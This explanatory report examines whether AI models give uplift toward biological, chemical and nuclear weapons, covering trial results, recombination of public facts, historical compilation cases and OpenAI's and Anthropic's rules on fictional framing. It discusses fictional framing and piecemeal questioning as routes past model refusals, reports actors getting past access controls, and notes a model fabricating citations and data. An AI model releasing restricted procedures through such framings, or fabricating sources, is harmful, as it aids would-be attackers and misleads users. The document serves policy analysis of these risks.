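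Hong and colleagues found some signs of a benefit in their more detailed results. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. On one of the easier tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a relative uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but it may have had no effect.

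Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave usable instructions for routine work but often got details wrong on the task that required the most exact design, and such errors are hard for novices to notice.

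The two results are compatible if success has two stages, getting a correct design and then executing it. If a model raises the chance of a correct design from 5% to 17%, and one in ten people with a correct design can execute it, the chance of overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The relative uplift is still 3.4, but the absolute uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 1.2. Difficult execution reduces the danger of a correct design but doesn't eliminate it, and it will offer less protection if models become able to help with execution too.

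Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by practice and rarely write down. Researchers disagree about how much protection this offers. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that safety assessments which rely on this barrier create a false sense of security, because models can put much of what matters for success into words. A small Anthropic trial in 2024 gives this argument some support. It found no uplift among eight people doing basic laboratory work, but mainly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Results from the much larger Active Site trial were mixed, since novices found one supposedly difficult skill easier than expected and the more complex tasks much harder.

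### What Anthropic found in Fable 5

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that its assessments show its model Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, for example in developing a biological weapon. The company therefore screens biology requests to the model with classifiers. It describes uplift as giving people capabilities that "they could not find anywhere else". This report defines uplift more broadly, to include making it much easier to find and use what is already available elsewhere.

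Much of the evidence comes from the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Testers mostly used an early version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards. In an exercise on chemical weapons, non-experts with the model did significantly better than a comparison group with only the internet, and the overall uplift was moderate. In another trial, five teams of three worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but close examination found critical gaps in every team's plan.

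Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using AI and gave every pair 16 hours to solve a defensive problem in plant biology. Three of the biologists specialized in the relevant field and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' pairs outperformed all three of the field specialists' pairs, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But the study had only six pairs, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

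Reviewers also found that Mythos 5 tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, overestimated its first plans, and fabricated some citations and data. Its protocols stayed superficial until an expert improved them. The model was more useful to users who knew more, so in this respect experts may have more to gain than novices.

In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic now assumes its models can help novices and so concentrates its testing on experts. The reviewers rightly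 ask for larger evaluations with human participants, because the recent conclusions rest on smaller and less controlled comparisons than the Active Site trial.

The careful laboratory trial that failed to find uplift tested models from mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since, which helps explain how a company could be so confident of uplift a year later. On a test of practical virology questions, experts score about 22%. Novices using mid-2025 models scored about 28% in Zhang and colleagues' study, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% by itself. Mouton and colleagues warned in 2024 that their own finding might not last, and Anthropic made the same point about that finding once newer models did better.

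A finding of no uplift therefore goes out of date quickly, while a finding of uplift lasts longer, at least while the comparison is with the same older tools. Mid-2025 models were already beating experts on the virology test, but their users still failed in the laboratory, so a higher score doesn't translate directly into more people finishing the work. Only a new laboratory trial could show how much has changed.

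There is little evidence from real misuse. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. The company saw these cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get past its access controls, not as a sign of imminent threats uplifted by Claude. It added that intent is hard to determine.

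### "It is already on the internet"

People who think models refuse too much often argue that if anyone can find a fact with a search engine, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and a refusal protects nobody. Mouton and colleagues used a form of this argument in 2024. They found that the models' troubling answers generally mirrored what was readily available online, and inferred that the models did not add much risk. OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected. Since biological attacks have still been rare, they thought limited access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information.

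The "it's public" argument rightly compares a model's answer with what people can already find. Refusing to tell a novelist what any encyclopedia says about a restricted device frustrates the novelist without making anyone safer. At the levels of existence and principle, public availability is usually a sufficient reason to answer. It can be a good reason at higher levels too, if the person asking already has the right source open and can follow it. One team in the RAND exercise said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature.

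The argument is weak because it treats the availability of information as if it were a chance of success. People with only the internet often don't do well, which suggests that public information is not as good as help. They averaged 25% on the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial and about 5% on Zhang and colleagues' problems. Much of what they needed was presumably online, but they had to find it, recognise it and apply it correctly.

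A model can help a novice choose which sources to trust. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a novice has little basis for choosing between two confidently written pages that disagree. In the one set of problems where Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI, every participant received the scientific paper that the task was based on. Participants with models averaged 53% and those without averaged 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the models' advantage disappeared because nobody had to find the paper. But participants had also missed part of their instructions and some models refused to help, so the result only hints that help with selecting sources matters.

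Models can also correct errors. A chat model can try to explain what is wrong with a half-finished attempt, which a web page cannot do. In the same study, the share of answers showing major error correction was 37 percentage points higher when people had models, though this estimate is very imprecise and an AI system did the labelling. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. Someone who checks whether an answer contains any secret facts would miss this kind of help, because a correction may contain none.

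Tailoring means fitting an answer to one person's tools, skills and budget. None of these studies measured it separately, so the case that it adds uplift rests mostly on common sense. A textbook is written for readers with the same equipment as its author, whereas a model can adapt a design to what the user already has. Alternate-history requests that specify "with the tools of the day" call for this kind of adaptation, and the adapted design may not be in any library even if the information behind it is widely available.

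A model can fail at each of these jobs and leave its user worse off, which makes the uplift negative. Some of the RAND teams spent so long checking their model's claims that they doubted it had helped at all, and some of the laboratory novices received wrong details that looked authoritative. But such errors tend to become less common as models improve, so they are a poor safeguard.

"It is already on the internet" is therefore a good test for a single fact but a poor one for a design or a procedure. For those, a model should consider how much searching, checking and adapting it takes to get from the public material to the answer, and how much of that work it would be doing for the user. Combining public facts can also produce a design or procedure that nobody has published, which the next section discusses.

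### No study varied the frame

None of these studies tested whether a fictional or hypothetical frame changes uplift. In each controlled comparison, the groups differed in whether they had a model or in which model they had. The RAND teams played attackers in invented scenarios, but the teams without a model had the same scenarios, so the exercise could not measure the effect of the fiction. To measure that, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same technical content, plainly to one and inside a story to the other, and compare how well they did at a harmless task.

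Until someone does, the best guide is the earlier reasoning about what carries over, which suggests that the story around a design makes little difference to the person building it. A frame could lower uplift if it led a model to leave out or invent details, and it could raise the risk if it led a model to give an answer it would otherwise have withheld. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 could not have detected that second effect, because participants used a model whose safeguards the company had already removed.

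## When known parts add up to something new

Recombination means joining public facts or parts into a design that is not itself public. A model that does this gives its user something no search would have found, even though a search could have found each piece.

Recombination shows that certain familiar parts, put together in a certain way, will do something. It differs from looking things up, where the answer already exists and the model only has to find or recall it. If the novelist asks how a Roman pump worked, a book on Roman engineering has the answer. Recombination also differs from original discovery, which adds a fact that nobody had, usually through an experiment or a measurement.

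The information scientist Don Swanson produced a harmless example in the 1980s. One group of medical articles dealt with fish oil and another with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, and neither drew on the other. Together, they implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial with 32 patients. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they can reveal useful information not apparent in either alone.

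A design that a model puts together from sound parts is only a conjecture until somebody tests it. It can still fail, which lowers the uplift it gives. But a good conjecture still helps people decide which test to run.

### The part-to-whole argument

Someone who wants a full answer from a model can argue that the answer consists only of facts the model may share, and that if the model may share every part, it may share the whole. This rule is tempting because it is simple to apply and would stop a model from refusing out of vague suspicion.

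The most careful defence of something like this rule comes from a classification officer at Oak Ridge, inside the US government's secrecy system. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) gives each item of information a number for the damage its release would do. An unclassified item does no damage, so it scores zero, and the total for any number of unclassified items is also zero.

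The sum is correct, but dangers don't always add up this way. Releasing two things together can be far more dangerous than the sum of the dangers of releasing each alone, even when each alone is harmless. For example, a safe's six-digit code contains only the ten digits on its keypad, which everyone knows, but a person who learns which of the million possible codes is correct can open the safe.

Quist partly allows for this by limiting the rule to compilations that a clerk could make, such as a map of who owns each plot in a township, drawn from public records. A technical handbook is different because its compiler needs expertise to decide which data are reliable. Quist counts that selection as new information, which may itself deserve secrecy. So even on this defence, the rule doesn't cover most requests for designs, because a clerk couldn't answer them.

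### Putting together a Roman steam engine

The Romans had bronze pumps with cylinders, pistons and valves, and they used cranks in water-powered saws. Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. The novelist can look up each of these and might conclude that Rome nearly had the engine.

A designer would first have to choose among the parts. Hero's ball is far too weak to drive a mill, even though it already runs on steam. The pump is more useful, although it has nothing to do with steam, but someone has to see that it could work in reverse, with steam moving the piston and the piston doing the work. There are usually a vast number of wrong choices. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) reports that the US Patent Office sorts technologies under about 161,000 codes. That allows roughly 13 billion pairs, before counting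 combinations of three. Only a small fraction of the possible combinations become inventions, partly because many would be useless.

The chosen parts then have to work together. A cylinder that holds cold water well enough may leak steam, the leather around its piston may not survive the heat, and a boiler made like a cooking pot will burst under high pressure. The first successful piston engines, in the eighteenth century, avoided high pressure. They filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston in. A model that suggests this design solves the boiler problem by changing the engine, which is a solution that no description of a Roman boiler contains.

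Business researchers make a similar distinction. Tuna (2019), in *Architectural knowledge generation*, separates knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of the interfaces between them, and argues that makers of complex products need both. The distinction goes back to *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), a study of companies that made chip-making equipment. Established firms knew the parts as well as anyone, but when an innovation rearranged existing technologies, they found it hard to recognise and correct what they had got wrong.

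The smiths also need to do the work in the right order, which a list of parts doesn't show. They need a way to make a smooth, round cylinder before they can fit a tight piston, and they should test the boiler before connecting it to anything.

A model can tell the novelist all of this because the finished device is a steam engine. If the request were for a restricted device, the answer might also consist entirely of public facts about ordinary parts. But by choosing the parts, fitting them together and putting them in order, the model would be giving a dangerous person the help they lacked.

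### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined them the next year. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could do the same. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression. The project ended in 1967 with a finished design, after about three person-years of work, and a veteran weapons designer later told the team that it would have worked.

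Officials classified everything about the physicists' project except that it used unclassified sources and that it succeeded. When the Department of Energy released the reports, its reviewers removed all discussion of the open publications the team had consulted, along with their bibliography entries. These removals make sense if compiling the reading list took expert judgment, because the list would show the next team where to look. The part-to-whole rule can't explain them, since anyone could read those publications.

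The experiment is much weaker evidence that just anyone could repeat it. James Frank, the designer who edited the project's summary report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also have calculations run on the laboratory's computers. They produced only a design, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Still, their three person-years of very able work give some idea of the effort needed to combine the known parts, and a model that combined them would save its user that effort.

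### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that the article contained only data that any diligent person could find. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that even public information could become dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

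Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He reasoned that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized nation "by-pass blind alleys", though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need advanced industry and many skilled people. He also saw no plausible reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, much as most readers of a thriller don't need a procedure that works.

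The ruling is only partly about recombination, because Warren also concluded that some vital concepts in the article were not public. The injunction also did not last. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After a newspaper printed another letter disclosing the secret, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November.

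Withholding a design assembled from known parts therefore works only while few people are able and willing to assemble it themselves, and the lawsuit seems to have given several people a reason to try. A model's refusal attracts far less attention. But if the model explains exactly which connection is sensitive when it refuses, it gives the user the same kind of pointer as a reading list.

### When officials classify a compilation

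*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets American officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association must meet the ordinary standards for secrecy, and the separate items must not already reveal it. Compiling many public facts is therefore not enough by itself, though the size of a compilation can be a reason to check. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy, under an earlier order with the same wording, told its classifiers to consider the rule because of the large volume of data it was sending and storing.

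Quist had objected to this practice years before, arguing that if a compilation reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake earlier, because at least one of the pieces should have been secret. Quist compares the secret to a jigsaw puzzle that an adversary can put together unless somebody keeps back a key piece. This is good advice for an office that still controls the pieces, but an AI developer usually doesn't, because they are already in print. The developer can withhold only its model's work in joining them.

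Quist also assumes that whoever receives the information is highly qualified and already knows everything public on the subject. Such a person gains little from a compilation of public facts, but a novice may gain a lot, since finding the right sources is part of what holds novices back. A model can therefore give uplift by gathering facts, even when gathering them takes no expertise.

Disclosure in small steps is harder to deal with. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. How to treat a list of 23 silos, or of 499, went unanswered. In a long conversation with a model, a user can similarly ask for one more harmless part in each message. No single answer looks like a design, so the model has to consider what the conversation adds up to so far as well as the latest question.

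### Data hazards and idea hazards

Known parts can combine into a detailed specification or a single sentence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the risks of each in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a suitably prepared person may be able to work them out.

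If steam engines were dangerous, the dangerous thing to tell a skilled Roman engineer would be that steam can drive a pump backwards. That sentence includes no dimensions or procedure, but it supplies the connection the engineer was missing. This qualifies the earlier claim that a model can usually answer at the level of principle. The claim holds when the principle is already in every encyclopedia, as it is for most famous devices, but answering this way is less safe when the principle is itself the new combination.

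Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can help others copy it. The Livermore physicists similarly noted that, unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, they knew from the start that a bomb could be built.

Bostrom argues that repeating a published idea can also add risk, because someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and attention to one of them narrows the search. He calls this an attention hazard. Models could easily refuse too much on this ground. A novelist who names a device has already found it, so a general answer about it draws little extra attention. The concern is greater when a user asks the model to pick the most destructive option from many. Software can also do the searching. Urbina et al. (2022) warned in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that programs for finding medicines could be used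 to find toxic compounds.

### Nearly all engineering is recombination

Almost everything engineers do involves joining known parts, so doing so isn't suspicious in itself. The light bulb, for example, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Youn and colleagues found that 77% of US patents granted between 1790 and 2010 carry at least two technology codes. The share with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period. The codes describe only what is new about an invention, so if anything these figures understate how often inventions combine parts. About six in ten new patents introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reuse existing combinations.

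A model that declined whenever known parts formed a new whole would refuse to help design a wheelchair, an irrigation system, or a steam engine. That is a decisive reason to reject any rule against recombination itself. But it doesn't justify the part-to-whole argument, because a model can reject that argument and still help with nearly every design by judging the whole as well as the parts.

A model can decide most cases by what the finished design does. If it is a wheelchair, it doesn't matter how original the design is or how much of it the model supplied. Cases are harder when a finished product, such as a pump, can also be a component of a larger machine. Judging every component by the worst machine it could go into would again rule out ordinary help, so a model needs some sign, in the request or earlier in the conversation, of what the larger machine is.

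If the whole could do harm, the next consideration is how severe that harm would be. Warren's opinion relied on a "disparity of risk," meaning that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error but cannot reverse a loss of life. That reasoning suits weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. It would be badly out of proportion for a tool that helps burglars, because the harm is real but limited and the police can often do something about it.

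The model should also consider how much of the work of combining the parts its answer would do. A user who asks about the strength of one bolt in a finished design has already done nearly all of that work, while a user who brings only a goal and a list of materials is asking the model to do the rest. The section on thresholds discusses how to score the model's share. Even a small share can be a great help, because an expert may be missing only the one connection that makes the design work.

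### Why alternate history raises the problem so often

An alternate-history request for a design typically sets a date, which determines what parts were available, and then asks for something nobody at the time made from them. Answering it is therefore recombination almost by definition. For example, the answer to how the Romans made concrete is in the historical record, but the answer to how they could have made a steam engine with a piston is not, because they never made one.

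In many cases the complete design already exists, as with steam engines, which engineering textbooks explain. But adapting a textbook engine to the tools of the scenario's period still means combining parts in a new way, because each substitute part forces changes in the others.

The model's modern knowledge also shortens the search. More than a thousand years passed between the Roman pumps and the first successful piston engines. This was partly because few people had both cheap fuel and a pressing need for the machine, and partly because inventors had to find out which ideas didn't work. A model can help the smiths in the story build a working engine without first trying the dead ends that Warren worried about.

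Many alternate-history requests don't require the model to combine known parts into a design. A novelist who asks how railways would have changed Rome's grain supply wants to know the consequences, so the model can assume the engine exists. Recombination becomes an issue when the novelist asks how Roman smiths put the engine together.

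## What developers' published rules say about fictional and hypothetical framing

A novelist might ask how Roman smiths in an alternate history put a steam engine together. Developers who publish rules for their models have to decide whether this kind of fictional or historical framing may change the answer. Under OpenAI's rules, framing can change a model's tone and allow some subjects it would otherwise avoid, but it never permits the model to give the steps for doing something dangerous. Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, but it leaves more of the rest to its model's judgment than OpenAI does.

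### What a frame can change under OpenAI's 2025 rules

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build applications on the model, then those of users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and a user can override them without mentioning them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies some swearing, so the usual guideline against swearing no longer applies.

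A fictional or hypothetical frame can therefore greatly change how the model applies the lowest-ranked rules in this order, but it has no effect on the highest-ranked ones. The model is also not supposed to let a user's message affect how it interprets a higher rule. If a novelist invented a Rome whose laws required every workshop to publish its methods, the model's own rules would not change.

OpenAI also sorts the content it restricts into three classes, and a frame has a different effect on each.

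| Class | Examples | Can a frame change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No, whether the content is fictional or real |
| Restricted | Information hazards, sensitive personal data | No, though the model may rework text that the user supplies |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Yes, in artistic, historical, scientific and similar contexts |

OpenAI uses "information hazards" more narrowly than Bostrom did. Its rule bans detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. It is a root rule, and it covers the restricted device.

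Treating gore and dangerous procedures differently makes sense. Gore affects people as they read it, and an artistic or historical context changes how they take it. A dangerous procedure causes harm when someone later carries it out, and by then the context no longer matters.

OpenAI states that models may not produce restricted content even for informational or historical purposes. The rule does not mention fiction, but its only exception is for reworking the user's own text, so a novel is not exempt either. The ban on disguised content also suggests this, since a procedure recited by a character is easier to read than one in cipher.

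One of the three examples under OpenAI's ban on information hazards is framed as a hypothetical. The user's question about a dangerous biological sample begins with "Suppose", and the model should refuse outright. OpenAI comments that a hard refusal suits malicious intent. This explanation is odd because the user has stated no intent, and OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. A better reason to refuse is that the answer would be equally usable whatever the user's intent.

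### Text the user has already written

If the novelist pastes in a draft chapter about the restricted device, the exception for reworking text allows the model to translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar, even if the model would have refused to write the technical passages itself. The model must stay within what the user supplied. It may not add dangerous material, fill in missing parts, or correct instructions intended for something harmful. It also may not use a title or link from the user to fetch such material. These limits apply even when the user has a legitimate research purpose.

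OpenAI gives two main reasons for allowing this much, both about uplift. The user already has the text, so reworking it adds very little risk, and many other tools can do the same job without advanced AI.

The arguments are more convincing for spell-checking than for paraphrase. A novice may have a research paper but be unable to use it until a model rewrites it in terms they can follow. OpenAI partly addresses this by allowing only "limited" requests and telling the model not to refine dangerous details. Applying this fixed rule still takes judgment, because the model must decide when a clearer paraphrase has become a refinement.

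The novelist will notice the limits most when asking for a technical check. A model can improve the smith's dialogue, but it should not explain why the device in the chapter would fail or how to fix it. This restriction is sensible because correcting errors can also help someone build a working device.

### The shopkeeper and the bomb

OpenAI acknowledges in the shoplifting example that a model may give information in one framing that it would refuse in another. But the example comes under the rule about assuming good intentions, which does not override the specific bans, and the shopkeeper's list contains no instructions. The framing affects whether the model discusses the subject at all, but the ban on steps applies either way.

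OpenAI has changed its reasons for the shoplifting example. In the first Model Spec, from 2024, it connected refusing to give shoplifting tips with obeying the law. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that American law usually protects general explanations of how to do something illegal, as long as the speaker does not direct or incite anyone to do it. He accepted the rule but wanted OpenAI to admit that its reasons were social norms and the company's image. By 2025, OpenAI's discussion of the example focused on the user's intentions and human misuse.

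The 2025 Spec's examples show the effect of a frame more clearly because they all concern the same imaginary bomb. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given size should get the answer, with a short caution. A user who wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives should get a refusal, and OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model refuses and then gives the volume anyway. A user who asks for the steps to build the bomb should not get them, even though this user, like the first, has stated no bad purpose. The model may instead offer to describe how engineers design harmless devices.

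A stated harmful purpose can therefore lead a model to withhold something harmless, but a good purpose cannot lead it to provide dangerous steps. A model could misapply this to fiction, where characters often have bad purposes. OpenAI's rule is about what the user intends. If a villain in a user's thriller needs to know the volume of a sphere, a model that refused to give it would be mistaking the villain's intent for the user's.

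### What changed in October 2026

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and also accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A fictional or hypothetical frame does not change the firm boundaries, but foreseeing consequences takes judgment, and the frame could be part of the evidence.

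Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles are the same as before. In the 2025 text, these include a commitment that OpenAI's models should never facilitate the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions any change to the ban on actionable steps, but both are short news items, so this is only weak evidence that the wording is the same.

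Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its root rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He thinks this is a mistake, though most of the main elements remain. The change probably won't affect a model's answer to a flagrant request, but it might affect its answer to a borderline one, where the model has to rely on the purpose of a rule.

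The new guidance on context is mostly about memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the update, a model should not use earlier conversations, stored memories, files or tool results merely because they are available, since they may be out of date, misleading or unsuitable for the audience. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. In one example, a model that knows a user is pregnant must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

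This guidance could help the novelist in a small way. If someone has spent a week discussing a book set in a Roman workshop and then asks how "they" sealed the cylinder, the model can reasonably answer it as a question about the book. But KIberblick reports that preferences the model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same level or above, so a root rule still outranks anything the model infers about the user's purpose from that week of discussion.

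In the 2025 version, OpenAI already had the rule that a model should treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation. It explained that a model should behave the same way in training, in tests and in real use so that measurements of its safety are meaningful. In 2026, OpenAI put the rule in a new section on human oversight. Mowshowitz quotes it as a root-level rule, even though OpenAI moved its general section on controlling side effects from root down to user level. He also wonders why the rule covers only side effects, when the direct effects of an action are presumably just as real.

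The rule concerns actions, so it does not settle what a model may write in a story. It matters when a model can both write and act. If a user tells an agent with access to a purchasing account that it is running a simulated Roman foundry, the agent should assume that any order it places for bronze is real unless it is explicitly told otherwise, for example when a developer has connected it to a dummy account. Users cannot lift the ban on dangerous steps with such an instruction.

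### Anthropic's constitution and the case for judgment

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets a few absolute limits and otherwise relies broadly on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the gap, if anything. Fictional framing cannot override an absolute limit, just as it cannot override a root rule. Outside those limits, a model that uses judgment can treat a novelist's purpose as a reason to answer, and weigh it against what the answer would enable and who else might send the same message (see the next section).

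The best argument for judgment is that fixed rules tend to cover too much. OpenAI's ban on actionable steps applies to anything illicit as well as to weapons of mass destruction. The same root rule covers a novelist whose heroine picks the lock of a Roman granary and one whose heroine builds the restricted device. At worst, an accurate lock-picking scene could help someone commit a burglary, and a hobbyist's manual could help just as much. A model that could weigh the stakes would probably help with the granary scene. Under a literal reading of the rule, it would have to settle the less useful question of whether picking a lock in a story is an illicit activity.

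The words "detailed" and "actionable" in these rules also leave gaps. They make clear how to treat a complete procedure or a passing mention, but not a description of one part and its dimensions. They also don't help a model judge whether a design from a fictional or hypothetical setting would work in the real world, which requires understanding that particular design.

A few months before the update, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) made the case for explicit rules. It points out that a model can go only by what it sees in the conversation, and rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with an answer or what other safeguards exist. Specific rules replace many separate judgments and make answers to similar requests more consistent. This argument is especially strong for fiction, because adding a fictional frame to a request takes no effort. If a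 convincing novel were enough to get the procedure for a restricted device, access would depend on writing skill, which has little to do with trustworthiness.

OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need rules. Greater intelligence makes a model better at mathematics because mathematical answers are right or wrong, but how much risk to accept for a better novel depends on values that people dispute. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits should be, and the public would have no way to argue about them. Written rules also let users tell whether an irritating refusal is a mistake or a policy.

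Published rules also let outsiders check a developer's work. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how the developers wanted them to behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Publishing a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. But outsiders can measure these gaps only if developers state their intentions specifically enough to test, and a rule such as "use good judgment about fiction" is hard to test.

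Neither company relies entirely on one approach. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will not capture everything important about a model's behaviour, and that trust will depend increasingly on dispositions such as reasoning well about human values in context. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what people "really" want substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

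The main disagreement is over how serious a potential harm must be before a fixed rule applies. For weapons that could kill thousands, a fixed rule seems clearly better than case-by-case judgment, because a model cannot verify a user's stated purpose, a single mistake could be irreversible, and most novels lose little by leaving out the procedure. For burglary, judgment is preferable, because refusals would mostly affect honest writers and a mistake would do limited damage. OpenAI's ban extends to less serious harms than these reasons justify, unless its models interpret "detailed, actionable steps" more leniently when the stakes are low. The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that a persuasive framing can sway the model where no absolute limit clearly applies. How much that matters depends on how good the model's judgment is.

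### Examples that avoid the hard cases

Examples could make up for some of the vagueness in a rule. OpenAI says its examples are few and informative, and often pair a good and a bad reply to a difficult prompt "near an important decision boundary". The bomb examples fit that description well, because the request for the volume barely changes but the user's purpose reverses the answer.

Many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers, as Mowshowitz complains, because several considerations support the same answer. A model that gets such an example right may have learned any one of those considerations, or none in particular, and a reader cannot tell which would take priority if they conflicted.

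The 2025 ban on information hazards already had a similar weakness in how it covers fiction. Its examples are the biological question, a yes-or-no question about a controlled virus, and the request for bomb-building steps. None involves a novel or an alternate history, and none asks for a middle level of detail, such as a writer asking for the size and shape of one part. An example of that kind would teach a model more about fictional and hypothetical framing than another request for a bomb.

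OpenAI could fairly argue that a realistic hard case about a dangerous technology might itself reveal sensitive information, which is presumably why it blacked out parts of its biological example. But a harmless example could show the same reasoning. OpenAI could publish two requests for the same valve, both from a novelist writing about the same Roman workshop, with the valve used in a steam engine in the first request and in an unnamed restricted device in the second. The model would answer the first and decline the second, so readers would see that the story didn't affect the decision.

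## How cautious to be: thresholds and partial answers

A model may answer questions about a valve for a steam engine and decline them when the valve is for a restricted device, but it still needs a threshold for how dangerous a machine must be before it declines. Calibration means setting that threshold so that the harm prevented justifies the help withheld.

### One reply for everyone who might ask

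A model will give much the same reply to anyone who sends the same words, so each reply is in effect a policy. Since Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

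A model that considers everyone who might send the same request doesn't have to decide whether this novelist is honest. It can assume the novelist is honest, still decline to give the procedure for a restricted device, and say so without implying suspicion. The novelist may reasonably find it unfair to lose something because of what a stranger might do, but the stranger's victims would have even less say.

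Who is likely to send a request depends on its wording. Many people who ask what a Roman engine sounded like are writing or reading something, while fewer people ask how to seal a particular joint, and their aims are more practical. The likely senders also depend on the model's policy. If people learned that a model gives out procedures inside novels, those who wanted procedures would ask for them as fiction, and malicious senders would make up a larger share of the people using that frame.

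### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request for a design, and one of them is malicious. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each honest sender, or 9,999 units in total. It raises the malicious sender's chance of success by 0.001, and success would do 10 million units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 units. The benefit and the harm almost cancel out. (All these numbers are invented.)

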